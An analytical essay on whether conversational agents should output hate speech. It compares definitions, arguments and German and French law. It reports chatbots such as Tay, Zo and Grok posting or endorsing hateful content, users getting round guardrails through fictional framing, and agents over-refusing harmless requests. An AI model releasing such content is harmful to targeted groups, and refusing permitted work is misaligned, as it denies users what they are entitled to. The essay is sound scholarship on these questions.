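# Should a conversational agent produce hate speech? What is required of language model output

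## What it means for a conversational agent to release hate speech

A conversational agent is a deployed system that answers people in natural language. Current agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. People use these agents to write, translate, summarise and discuss almost anything, and some of what they supply or request is hateful. Suppose one user asks for a leaflet demeaning a religious group. Another user, a content moderator, asks for a translation of a similar leaflet, posted in a language she cannot read, so that she can decide whether it may stay online. An agent that fulfils both requests may produce nearly the same sentences twice. Most people would still judge the two replies differently, and a rule based only on the words in the output cannot explain why.

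For the purpose of a rule on what an agent may output, hate speech is expression that demeans, dehumanises or incites hostility against people because they belong to a protected group. Members of a protected group share a trait listed in a law or policy, such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. An agent releases hate speech when it outputs hateful content, whether by composing, reproducing, transforming or endorsing it. A release is not necessarily wrong. For example, an agent that translates a hateful post for a moderator releases hate speech, but it should probably provide the translation.

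### Where published definitions agree and part

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, an explainer for the general public. The UN's working definition covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. The Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), a recommendation to the governments of its member states, defines it as expression that incites, promotes, spreads or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination against people, or that denigrates them, because of a real or attributed characteristic.

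Developers have their own wording for hate speech. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, describes its published rules, the Model Spec, as its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The list of rule headings from a 2025 edition in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, includes an instruction to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups.

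All three definitions require an attack on people for what they are. The United Nations explicitly excludes communication about states, their symbols and officials, religious leaders or tenets of faith. Under its definition, a leaflet that calls believers subhuman is hate speech, while one that ridicules their doctrine is not. Real leaflets are often harder to classify, because a writer can attack a doctrine in order to demean the people who hold it.

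The lists of traits differ in a few places. The Council of Europe names age and gender identity, which the United Nations explainer does not; the United Nations adds descent, health status and economic or social origin. Not every government that adopted the Council's text accepted its list. Bulgaria reserved the right not to comply with the chapter that contains the definition, because its Constitutional Court had found the term "gender identity" incompatible with Bulgaria's legal order. Both lists are open-ended, which suits a declaration of principle better than it suits an agent. Someone who writes a rule for a model can leave the list open and let the model judge the unlisted cases, or close it and accept that the rule will not cover some groups.

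Definitions of hate speech disagree more about whether insults count than about which traits are protected. International law prohibits incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, and the United Nations says its working definition is broader than that. The Council of Europe also includes denigration alongside incitement, and it matches the response to the severity of the expression: criminal law for the worst, civil or administrative law for less severe cases, and education or counterspeech, which answers hateful claims with facts, argument or an appeal to respect, for offensive expression too mild to restrict. The word "hateful" in OpenAI's heading could cover either insult or incitement. A rule against incitement alone would let an agent write a demeaning leaflet as long as it didn't call for action against anyone, even if the legal definitions in force were broader.

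Neither international definition requires intent. The Council of Europe treats the speaker's intent as one factor in assessing severity, along with the political and social context, the speaker's status, the means of dissemination, the likelihood and imminence of harm, the audience, and the characteristics of the targeted group. An agent can observe few of these factors, because it has only the conversation and can at best guess who the audience is. It is also unclear who the speaker is when a model writes a text that a user requested. The absence of an intent requirement makes outputs easier to classify, because one can call a model's output hate speech without first deciding whether a language model can intend anything, or whether an agent that declines shows moral competence, meaning that it declines because of the morally relevant considerations.

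### Four kinds of release

The clearest way for a conversational agent to release hate speech is to compose it. When an agent writes a demeaning leaflet for a user, it supplies every sentence. The same is true when it writes a joke, a song or a batch of a hundred social media comments that express contempt for a group.

An agent reproduces hateful text when it repeats something that already exists, for instance a passage from a propagandist's speech that it recites from its training data or reads off a web page. This can happen even if the user didn't ask for anything hateful. *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022), a paper on chatbot safety, describes how the chatbot Alana read out part of a news article that included a statement unsuitable for children, that Santa Claus is dead. An agent that reads from the web can repeat racist statements from an article in the same way.

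Transforming starts from text that the user supplies, as with the moderator's leaflet. It includes translating, summarising, classifying and rewriting, which differ in how much of the hatred they preserve. A faithful translation keeps all of it. A neutral summary keeps the claims but drops most of the hostility, and a label such as "dehumanising, targets a religion" keeps so little that classification may not release any hate speech at all. Rewriting can add hatred. If a user pastes in a clumsy leaflet and asks for a more persuasive version, the agent composes hateful sentences that nobody had written before, even though the request was for an edit.

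An agent can endorse hate speech without using hateful words, for example by agreeing with a user who claims that the members of some ethnic group are born dishonest. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the reply "I agree with you!", which is objectionable only because of the statement it answers. A filter that scans only the agent's own words will let it through.

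It is hard to tell whether a reply agrees with a remark, even with the whole exchange in view. In their 2022 paper, Dinan and colleagues report on an earlier project in which annotators marked whether a reply agreed with, disagreed with or stayed neutral towards the previous utterance. The annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Classifiers trained on the task scored below 0.5 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Current models may well do better than those classifiers, which date from 2021. The low agreement between annotators is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that many replies to a hateful remark could be read as either agreement or mere politeness.

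### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A man who shouts a slur at his neighbour uses it, while a witness who repeats the slur in court mentions it. More generally, speakers use hateful words when they express hatred with them, and mention the words when they quote or describe them in order to discuss them. This distinction explains much of the difference between the leaflet and its translation. The moderator wants to know what somebody else wrote, and the agent reports it to her.

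Much of the work against hate speech involves mentioning it. The Council of Europe says journalists and other public watchdogs make an important contribution when they expose, report on, criticise and condemn hate speech, and they can hardly do that without conveying what it contained. But the Council's definition of hate speech also covers expression that spreads hatred, and a quotation can do that too, particularly a long one with little comment.

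Of the four kinds of release, only endorsement is always use; the others can be either use or mention. An agent may compose hate speech that nobody asserts, such as new lines for a novelist's bigoted character or invented examples for an engineer testing a hate speech detector. Reproduction can be use, as when somebody reposts an old slogan approvingly under his own name.

The distinction between using and mentioning hate speech is also weaker for an agent than for a witness in court. A witness's words stay attached to the testimony, but a user can copy an agent's output, delete the quotation marks and the explanation, and have a leaflet that works as well as if the agent had written it for him. A user can also ask for an example of what an extremist might write, in which case the agent isn't quoting anyone. The request may be sincere (teachers ask for such things) or a pretext, but the output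 is the same. That a request asks only for mention is a good reason to look favourably on it, but not enough to decide whether the agent should comply.

### Instigator, yea-sayer and impostor

The 2022 paper by Dinan and colleagues sorts harmful chatbot behaviour into three "effects". In the instigator effect, the system itself generates harmful content. In the yea-sayer effect, it responds inappropriately to harmful content from the user, typically by agreeing. In the impostor effect, it gives a false impression of its nature or abilities, for example by sounding like a medical expert.

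The best-known instigator is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew the same month. Turan, Schramowski and colleagues (2020) recount in *Alfie* that Tay began to post racist and sexually inappropriate messages after many exchanges with Twitter users. One post declared hatred of feminists and wished them all in hell. Dinan and colleagues cite Tay as a case of vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are messages that users write to draw out unsafe replies. They also point to the argument, made in a 2017 analysis, that designers must expect and plan for such attacks. Chatbots continued to release hate speech after that warning. Luda disappeared from Facebook over hate speech in January 2021, and xAI's Grok posted hateful text on X, formerly Twitter, in July 2025.

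Whether Tay's post about feminists is hate speech depends on the definition. Feminists share an opinion, and neither international list of traits includes opinion. On a strict reading of a closed list, the post would be vile but not hate speech. Most readers will take it as an attack on women, and an open-ended list allows that reading.

"Instigator" suggests that the system starts the trouble, which was only partly true of Tay. Dinan and colleagues tested five chatbots on four sets of 180 inputs each: innocuous small talk, ordinary Twitter messages, openly offensive messages, and conversations in which people had tried to goad a bot into unsafe language. The chatbots often produced more unsafe replies as the inputs grew worse, but some did better on the goading conversations than on the openly offensive messages, perhaps because the goading was too subtle for the chatbots or the detection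 tools to recognize. These systems were small by current standards, so the test doesn't show how often a present-day agent fails. It does show why an assessment needs to record the user's input as well as the system's output.

In their 2021 paper, Dinan and colleagues called the yea-sayer effect the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which matched patterns in what people typed and repeated their own phrases back to them. A later example is Microsoft's chatbot Zo. When a tester wrote that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied with a two-word grumble about women and a sad face. The effect includes meek or servile replies to abuse as well as endorsement. An agent that changes the subject after a hateful remark may have replied badly, but it has not released hate speech.

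The impostor effect mostly concerns dangers other than hate speech. In the paper's example, a person taking an opioid painkiller asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, how many drinks were safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that drinking until ten was fine. The effect involves hate speech only when an agent poses as, say, a geneticist and so lends authority to a claim of racial inferiority. In that case the agent has already composed or endorsed the claim, so one of the other two labels applies.

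Transformation has no obvious place in this scheme. The chatbots that Dinan and colleagues studied held open-ended conversations and had no set tasks, so the researchers did not have users like the moderator with her leaflet in mind. None of the three effects describes an agent that refuses to help her, either. A rule for present-day agents has to deal with two errors. In wrongful compliance, the agent supplies hateful content that it should have withheld. In wrongful refusal, also called false refusal or over-refusal, it declines a request that it should have met.

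### Who shapes the output, and whom it targets

Three parties shape what an agent prints. The developer trains the model and sets its basic rules. The operator deploys the model in a product and usually writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. The user makes the request. (The labels vary. OpenAI says "developer" for the party that is the operator here.)

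OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the instructions a conversational agent receives. Root rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody in a conversation can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by the operator's, the user's, and finally guidelines that even hints from the context can override. An operator that runs a moderation service can therefore explain in its system prompt that its users review reported posts, which makes a request to translate a hateful leaflet look routine. An operator that runs a homework helper for children can restrict what the same model will print. Quoted text has no authority by default, so if the leaflet ends with an order to pass it on, the agent should treat that order as part of the material. This rule resembles the distinction between use and mention, but it governs whom the agent obeys and doesn't settle what the agent may print.

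The agent has little information beyond the conversation. OpenAI notes that when an operator's software calls the model, the agent cannot determine whether there is a separate user or how its output relates to what that user sees. A translation of hate speech may go into a moderator's case file or directly to print.

The people the leaflet demeans are in a weaker position than any of these parties. OpenAI gives operators broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too heavily will do worse in an open market. Competition gives users some protection against wrongful refusal, since they can go elsewhere, but it does not protect the people the leaflet targets. They are not the operator's customers in this exchange, they cannot object to the reply, and they will usually never learn that anyone asked for it. Their interests affect the output only through rules that others have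 written, such as OpenAI's general principle of minimising harm.

Sometimes, though, the user is also a target. A woman who finds a slogan in a foreign language sprayed on the door of her mosque may photograph it and ask an agent what it means. A refusal meant to protect her group would leave her without the information she needs to decide whether to call the police.

The Council of Europe recommends that its member states actively reach out to the people hate speech targets and include their perspectives in laws and policies. A developer or operator could do the same when drafting a rule for an agent. It should not expect a single answer, because members of a group can disagree about quotation, satire and reclaimed slurs as much as anyone else.

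## Reasons for withholding hateful text and reasons for supplying it

A developer that asks the targets of hate speech what its agent should produce will hear reasons as well as demands. Philosophers have already examined most of these reasons, but mainly as they apply to human speakers, who address a public and mean what they say. A conversational agent's output may reach one reader in private, and the model behind it may have no beliefs or intentions, so some of the arguments apply to it better than others.

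### Norms that come from the conversation

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2023), in *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people talk to achieve something together, and that their purpose sets norms for what they say. An agent that joins a conversation should meet those norms. Citizens who discuss politics in public need to cooperate despite their differences, as people with an equal say. This requires civility, meaning speech that conveys respect, tolerance and consideration. Prejudiced speech denies some participants that respect, so an agent taking part in public political discussion should not produce it.

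Theories of democracy disagree about how much civility to demand, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find a shared minimum that rules out insults and threats. They say a conversational agent is not a citizen or a moral agent, so it has no right to free speech and cannot claim the tolerance that citizens owe to each other's opinions. They also distinguish civility from good manners, since a caste society can demand elaborate politeness that has little to do with respect. A courteous leaflet arguing that an ethnic group should lose the vote would presumably still breach their norm.

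The norm of civility protects participants in a deliberation, but a lot of hateful text comes from other kinds of conversation. A user at home who asks for a cruel joke about immigrants isn't deliberating with any immigrants. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept much of this objection. Creative writing aims at originality, and they concede that a requirement of civility does not transfer easily to a private exchange. They add that the agent may often have to avoid racist or homophobic comments even there, because a general-purpose agent can cause justified offence and reinforce stereotypes. They also reply that how artificial agents speak affects whether a whole society maintains its conventions of civility. This prediction is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

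The argument therefore gives clear guidance to the operator of a political forum but much looser guidance to the operator of a writing assistant for novelists. A general-purpose agent has to work out which norms apply, sometimes several times in one conversation.

### Appropriateness instead of safety

Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, also think that a list of harms is an inadequate standard. They criticise the assumption that a chatbot may say whatever is safe, which they call "safety-normativity". Their main example is LaMDA, a chatbot that Google trained to avoid outputs that risked harm, had unjust impacts on people with sensitive characteristics, or spread misinformation or opinions likely to provoke strong disagreement. They argue that users get around such rules, often by inventing a fictional setting, and that developers who respond with ever more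 restrictions end up with a bland chatbot of little use. For example, they report that ChatGPT declined to say what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would have.

Kempt and colleagues propose judging output by three forms of appropriateness. A reply is appropriate in the technical-discursive sense if it follows the rules that make conversation possible, such as being consistent and giving reasons. It is socially appropriate if it fits the customs of the people talking, and morally appropriate if it meets the obligations that every speaker has, whatever the context. Under this standard, an agent has a duty to say some things as well as a duty not to say others. For example, Kempt and colleagues hold that an agent ought to object to a user's racist remark even when nobody from the insulted group is present, although changing the subject may be safe.

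Kempt and colleagues themselves raise the main difficulty, which is that context determines what is appropriate and the user can supply the context. Vile speech is appropriate for a villain in a novel, so a user who sets up an elaborate enough story could obtain Holocaust denial. They answer with three further conditions, abbreviated PAVA. Positionality gives the chatbot a default role in conversation and rules out some others. Acceptability concerns which risks people could reasonably accept, and lets the chatbot reject a request as unacceptable before seeing what the output would look like. Value alignment requires the chatbot's behaviour to serve purposes that people have actually agreed on. They suggest testing all this with challenge sets, hand-made cases in which a reply could be safe but still inappropriate.

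These conditions identify decisions a developer has to make but don't settle many of them. For example, a developer who rules out the role of propagandist still has to decide whether the agent may write a propagandist's speech for a novel. Appropriateness does explain why the moderator should get her translation and why silence can be the wrong reply to a bigot, two judgments that a rule about safe output handles badly.

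### The public assurance of equal standing

Norms of conversation mostly concern the people who are talking, but the people demeaned by hateful text are usually not part of the conversation. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron focused on them in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He argued that all members of a decent society are entitled to go about their lives assured that others will treat them as equals, at work, in shops and on the street. That assurance depends on what people see around them. Hateful posters, leaflets and websites undermine it, and they also show bigots that others share their views. Waldron concluded that a society has good reason to keep such material out of public view. He was concerned with people's standing as equals rather than their hurt feelings. He was also defending laws against hate speech, so applying his argument to a chatbot's rules extends it.

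Some agents do speak in public. *Grok, Is This True?* (Kreuder, 2025) describes how Grok's posts in July 2025 blamed hatred of white people on people of Jewish descent and recommended Hitler as the man to deal with it. Anyone on X could read these posts, so Waldron's argument applies to them as it would to a billboard.

This argument has much less force against text that one person requests and reads alone, since nothing in the visible environment changes. Leaflets and batches of comments are often meant to be distributed, but the objection in those cases is to helping with a later public attack. A better reply is that an agent's policy can be public even if its conversations are private. If everyone knows that the most popular agent in the country will write contempt for Muslims whenever someone asks, Muslims have some reason to feel less secure, even if they never see an example, though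 how much less is hard to say. A library that lends out *Mein Kampf* doesn't seem to threaten anyone's standing, so it would matter whether people saw the agent's policy as a service to readers or as indifference to the people under attack.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue that a system further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy when it produces or reproduces representations of the world that involve that hierarchy. On this view, even private output has an effect, because the entrenchment happens when the text is generated, before anyone's beliefs change. Kempt and colleagues similarly hold that producing stereotyped text is usually wrong even if the stereotyped group never finds out. If so, privacy is no excuse. But the claim about reproduction seems too broad, because the moderator's translation would also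 entrench the hierarchy. Corvi and colleagues could answer that a translation has a different purpose and so doesn't demean anyone. That answer makes the harm depend on purpose, and it remains unclear what harm a sentence does if its only reader deletes it.

Waldron's argument depends very little on intention. A hateful poster alarms the people it describes no matter who wrote it, and passers-by cannot tell whether a person or a model did. The only partial exception is text openly labelled as machine-written. A hateful poster frightens people partly because they infer that some neighbour meant it. A label would weaken that inference, though somebody still had to put the poster up.

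### Speech that subordinates

Following the philosopher J. L. Austin, speech-act theorists distinguish what a speaker does in saying something (the illocution) from the effects on hearers (the perlocution). When a referee calls offside, for example, the call itself stops play. Rae Langton used the distinction in 1993 to argue that pornography subordinates women, and others extended the argument to racist speech. They argue that a speaker with authority can rank people, or change what others may do to them, by saying something, and that hate speech ranks a group as inferior and licenses its mistreatment. On this view, a speaker with the right authority subordinates the group in uttering hate speech, apart from any harm it causes afterwards.

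The obvious objection is that most bigots have no authority over anybody. Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, give the example of a fan in the stands, who can shout "offside" without making it so. Ishani Maitra, who named this the authority problem, replied that a speaker can acquire authority when others do not challenge him. In her example, a man on a subway train abuses an Arab woman while the other passengers say nothing. Mary Kate McGowan pointed out that ordinary remarks change what is permissible in a conversation without any special authority. In Holdier and Weirich's illustration, once a guest at a holiday dinner says the yams are burnt, the others can mention it too. *The authority of hate speech* adds that the authority can be epistemic, like an expert's, as well as practical, and that hearers and bystanders contribute to it by what they do and fail to do.

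Holdier and Weirich apply this to AI romance systems, which are chatbots that play an intimate partner. They accuse these systems of ranking women as characters without wills of their own, and suggest three sources for the systems' authority. A system that enough people use may come to set norms, and they cite figures of 660 million users and 10 billion conversations for the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice, although not all of its uses are romantic. Large technology companies could lend their standing to such a product. Users also leave the system's framing unchallenged when they go along with it, for instance by adjusting a slider from "shy" to "flirty".

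The parallel with a general-purpose agent is imperfect. Holdier and Weirich object to a message they find built into the product, in which the partner is always available and the user is always in control. An agent that writes one demeaning leaflet on request has no comparable design. It also speaks with little authority, because the user knows he is getting what he asked for. An agent has more authority when someone consults it for information. If a student asks whether an ethnic group is less intelligent by nature and the agent says it is, she may well take the answer as expert opinion.

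Privacy weakens the argument further. In Maitra's train example, the victim is present and the passengers' silence is part of the offence. When a user is alone with an agent, an unchallenged slur changes what those two may go on to say. It might also convince the user that contempt is acceptable elsewhere, but that is a causal claim and would need evidence. Holdier and Weirich say that data on whether romance systems increase misogyny are lacking, but reply that racist propaganda wrongs the people it caricatures even if no viewer acts on it. That may be true, but the reply is most convincing when someone has shown the propaganda to an audience.

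### Whether machine output is speech

Langton's argument also requires a speaker who performs an act, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can be one. On Paul Grice's account, a person who asserts something intends the hearer to form a belief, partly by recognising that intention, so a model without intentions cannot assert anything. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) lists Reto Gubelmann, and Zachary Rosen with Rick Dale, among those who deny that language models perform speech acts. *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* applies the same reasoning to insults, arguing that they require intent and an understanding of the words' social weight. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on Jürgen Habermas to argue that chatbots are not proper communicative agents. On this view, they adapt to what users type but do not reflect on norms and change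 their conduct accordingly.

Others think these requirements are too human. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever expect a less human-centred notion of assertion to cover machines. Williams and Bayne themselves take a middle position, that chatbots make proto-assertions. Chatbots have the function of informing people, they switch between stating, joking and quoting, and they defend or retract what they have stated. But they may not fully understand their words, and it is doubtful that they have full beliefs and intentions, or that losing credibility is bad for them as it is for a human liar. Williams and Bayne compare them to toddlers who answer "zoo!" when asked about their day. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses a similar compromise, "quasi-assertion", on which a model's sentence may pass on information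 much as a person's would, even if no belief or decision lies behind it.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings whether or not the chatbot has a mind. They treat whether the chatbot itself means anything by them as a separate question. On this view, a sentence that calls a group vermin is demeaning wherever it comes from. That is enough for classifying an output, for Waldron's argument, and for most of a rule on hate speech.

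This isn't enough to show that the agent has subordinated anyone, so some writers look for a speaker among the people around the model. Holdier and Weirich compare the model to a traffic light, which cannot speak but through which a transport authority gives orders. They count the whole romance system as the speaker and hold its designers responsible for the features that carry the message. Williams and Bayne doubt that a general-purpose chatbot is anyone's proxy, since no particular person stands behind a given reply. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects the proxy view and concludes that either chatbots do not speak at all or we must broaden our notion of responsibility. The second part of the essay on AI slurs holds that people may still reasonably take offence, provided they direct it at the institutions whose choices shaped the model.

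The speech-act argument therefore remains fairly strong for public agents and for agents that people treat as authorities. When a leaflet is produced in private, the user who later hands it out does the subordinating, and the agent's side is accused of helping.

### Complicity and scale

Helping someone commit a wrong is itself wrong, at least if one can foresee the wrong and has no good enough reason to help. Distributing a leaflet that demeans a religious group wrongs its members, and someone who supplies the text contributes substantially to that wrong. An agent should therefore withhold hateful text when it has good reason to expect such a use. Even if a model cannot be an accomplice because it has no intentions, the company that sets its rules can be, so this argument doesn't depend on resolving questions about machine speech.

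The complicity argument is hard to apply because nobody at the company knows what a given user will do. Kempt and colleagues discuss a request to describe the 2021 storming of the US Capitol in the voice of a supporter of QAnon, a far-right conspiracy theory. The user might want to glorify the attack online or to portray a radicalised man in a book that condemns it. We don't call a hardware shop complicit in every murder with a hammer, because hammers have thousands of innocent uses. A hundred varied comments that insult the same minority have few, though an engineer who is testing a hate speech detector has one and can explain it. Complicity therefore grows with the likelihood of abuse, with how closely the text fits the abuse, and with how much of the work the agent did.

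A developer's decision about whether to supply hateful text applies to every similar request. Someone who drafts a racist monologue for a novelist friend can judge the novelist's intentions, but a developer has to set a policy for strangers, and a small proportion of bad users can be a large number of people. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent receives a million requests a year for demeaning text and that users distribute the result of one request in a hundred. Fulfilling every request would put 10,000 new pieces of hate speech into circulation each year.

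The same figures also reveal a weakness in the argument, since a refusal turns away 990,000 people who would not have circulated anything. Scale increases the harm from both errors, so it does not by itself favour either. Defenders of refusal can reply that the two harms differ in size. Someone who is refused a racist joke loses little, whereas a historian who cannot get a source translated loses something that matters. They can also argue that making hateful text easy to produce in bulk does further harm, since a hundred fabricated comments can make one man's prejudice look like public opinion.

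### The text is available anyway

People who favour supplying the text often say that refusing is pointless. They argue that refusing inconveniences people with honest purposes, which is justified only if it prevents harm. Hateful text fills parts of the internet, anyone can write more, and some models have no safeguards, so a refusal prevents almost no harm.

The second premise holds for a notorious slogan but not for new work. A user may not be able to find fifty versions of a fluent leaflet about his own town's mosque, in a language he writes badly. It is also a poor excuse to say that a rival would have supplied the leaflet, and we would not accept it from a printer. Defenders of the argument can reply that a determined user will get the leaflet out of the agent anyway. Kempt and colleagues note that people had broken through the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-4 within days of its publication,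 and they advise developers to assume that users can reach anything the system hasn't made wholly inaccessible. Still, a refusal that skilled people can get around may stop a careless or half-hearted user, so even imperfect refusals can reduce the amount of hate speech in circulation.

### Reading, testing and rebutting repugnant views

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that we lose something when we silence even a false opinion, because people who never hear the truth challenged forget why it is true. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, contends in *HATE* (2018) that the better remedy for hateful speech is to answer it with more speech. By this reasoning, agents should supply repugnant views to those who ask, because people can test and rebut only views they have access to, and many now get their information from agents.

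The free-speech interest in a chatbot's output belongs to the user. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) reports that a Polish minister, speaking about Grok in July 2025, said freedom of speech belongs to humans and not to AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would agree. But the philosopher Étienne Brown observes in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that freedom of expression, as Europeans and Americans often understand it, includes a right to seek and receive information. Restricting what a chatbot may output can therefore frustrate users even when they remain free to say anything they like. Brown does not think this settles the matter, because the right could be read as requiring governments either to leave chatbots alone or to step in so that citizens are well informed.

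Many readers who want to understand a racist theory can learn what it claims and why it is wrong from a neutral summary, without the insults. But some readers need the exact wording, such as a juror who has to know what the defendant wrote or a historian studying how propaganda worked on people. Mill also thought people should hear an opposing view from someone who believes it, not only from their own teachers. His argument favors supplying authentic texts over composing new ones, because an agent that makes up a racist speech may present a view that nobody holds.

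### The cost of broad bans

A ban broad enough to block all hateful text will also block text that only resembles or discusses it. Scholars, novelists, comedians and the groups under attack are among the people who handle such text most often. A broad ban therefore places much of its burden on people who are studying or resisting hatred, which is a reason to supply what they ask for.

Kempt and colleagues write that an over-restricted chatbot may end a conversation when a problematic term appears in passing or in a sentence someone wants translated. They cite work suggesting that such restrictions marginalise minority voices, and they mention communities whose members greet each other with words that outsiders would find deeply offensive.

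These complaints are arguably about crude rules. Their examples date from 2023, and a better model can tell a question about a Jewish president from an attack on Jews. But even an agent that understands reclaimed slurs perfectly cannot verify that the user belongs to the group that reclaimed them. The argument therefore supports a narrow rule and some trust in what users say about themselves, but it does not show that there should be no rule. Researchers would need to measure how often agents turn away such users.

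### Who decides for everyone

The last argument for supplying the text concerns the power of a few companies, whose agents now help with much of what people read and write. People disagree in good faith about where criticism of a group becomes hatred, and they did not choose these companies to settle the question. The argument is that the companies should not impose their own answer, so their agents should supply what users request within the law. Monti warns of domination through "linguistic value capture", in which models spread particular sets of norms through public discourse. Kempt and colleagues observe that human feedback in training tends to teach chatbots the customs of corporate America.

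A model that writes every racist leaflet on request reflects a decision by its developer, as much as one that refuses does. Such a decision may be a form of expression. Brown notes that the US Supreme Court, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, treated platforms' moderation guidelines as expressive choices, and he considers training a model at least as expressive. But he also doubts the court's reasoning, because it is not obvious that users take a refusal as a message from anyone.

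The argument is more persuasive as a demand for accountability. Kempt and colleagues want companies to publish the norms they train into chatbots and open them to debate. A company could also let operators vary its rules for particular audiences, or justify each restriction under the test that human rights law applies to governments. The company would still have its power, but other people could contest how it uses that power.

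### What follows for the four kinds of release

| Argument | Composing | Reproducing | Transforming | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms of the conversation | Withhold in public debate; more freedom in fiction | Supply if the discussion needs the quotation | Supply for analysis or moderation | Withhold |
| Public assurance | Withhold what is meant for display | Withhold what is meant for display | Little objection if the result stays private | Withhold, above all in public posts |
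| Subordination | Depends on the agent's authority | Weak objection when quoted as evidence | Weak objection | Strongest objection |
| Complicity | Strong objection if abuse is likely | Usually weak objection | Depends on the edit and its purpose | Objection if it encourages the user to act |
| Scale | Raises the stakes most | Raises them less | Raises the cost of refusing too | Spreads one prejudice to many users |
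| Availability | Weak reason to supply | Strong reason | Moderate reason | No reason |
| Reading and rebutting | Weak reason to supply | Strong reason | Strong reason | No reason |
| Cost of broad bans | Reason to allow fiction, satire and test data | Strong reason to supply | Strong reason to supply | No reason |
| Who decides | Some reason to supply | Reason to supply | Reason to supply | Reason against taking sides |

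Most of the arguments against hateful text apply most strongly to newly composed text and least to transformation and discussion. The subordination argument is an exception because it depends on authority. A single calm sentence in which the agent confirms that a group is inferior carries more authority than a demeaning poem that a user dictated line by line. Most of the defences of the other kinds of release also do not apply to endorsement. A person who wants to study or rebut a hateful claim needs to see it, but does not need the agent to agree with it. Even the complaint about corporate power counts against endorsement, since an agent that takes sides in millions of conversations has more influence than one that only passes texts on.

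Complicity is also an exception to the pattern, because it depends on what the user will do with the text. An agent that translates a recruitment pamphlet into three more languages for the group that printed it has composed nothing, yet it may help the group more than if it had written a clumsy pamphlet of its own. Reproduction is also harder to defend when the agent posts in public, since an old slogan on a public feed damages people's assurance as much as a new one. The argument from broad bans applies to some composition too, because a novelist writing about a lynching may need realistic dialogue for the mob, and she can't find her characters' lines in an archive.

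## What the law and developers' published rules require

Some hateful text is illegal to publish in at least some countries, so a developer needs to know the law before weighing whether to supply that text. Most of the relevant laws predate conversational agents and concern people who address the public, so it is often unclear how they apply to text that a machine writes for a single reader. Developers have also written their own rules, some much stricter than the law.

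### International human rights law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds most states, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds. Under Article 19(3), a state may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes three tests. The first, legality, requires a basis in law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the treaty, adds that the law must be public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids. The second requires one of the legitimate aims listed in the article, which are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. The third, necessity, rules out a ban where a milder measure would work.

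Article 20(2) obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. A leaflet urging readers to drive a religious minority out of town would fall within it, but a contemptuous joke about the same minority probably would not. The article doesn't mention disability or sexual orientation. The Committee's General Comment 34 (2011) adds that a law passed under Article 20 must still meet the three tests of Article 19(3). The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation to Article 20 because its constitution protects much of this speech.

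The treaty binds states, not companies. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights too, and critics often judge chatbot policies by the three tests. But a refusal needs less justification than a criminal law, because a user whose agent declines to write a leaflet can still write it himself, whereas a user whose government bans the leaflet may go to prison for it. The test of legality applies best to companies, since users of an agent, like citizens, can reasonably expect to find out the rules in advance.

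### Criminal law in Germany and France

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence to incite hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace. The same applies to attacking the human dignity of its members by insulting or maligning them. Both offences carry three months to five years in prison. The section also makes it a crime to approve of, deny or play down the Nazi genocide in public or at a meeting. France's press law of 1881 punishes public incitement to discrimination, hatred or violence with up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. Since 1990 it has set the same penalties for publicly contesting the crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal judged.

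Most of these offences apply only to public statements. A man in Lyon who asks an agent for an essay denying the Holocaust and reads it alone has published nothing, but if he posts it, he has probably committed a crime, even though the agent wrote it. France also punishes incitement in private, but only as a minor offence. German law can apply before anything is published, because Section 130 covers people who produce hateful material in order to distribute it or to help someone else do so. A company that knowingly supplied leaflets to a neo-Nazi group could be prosecuted on that basis. But criminal liability generally depends on what a person knew or intended, and a developer seldom knows that much about a single request. Section 130 also forbids giving such material to anyone under eighteen, which matters to operators whose users include children, such as the operator of a homework helper.

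German law exempts art, scholarship, teaching and reporting from its provisions on distributing hateful material and denying Nazi crimes. The exemption resembles the distinction between use and mention, but it is broader because it can cover a villain in a novel who asserts a hateful claim as well as a historian who quotes one.

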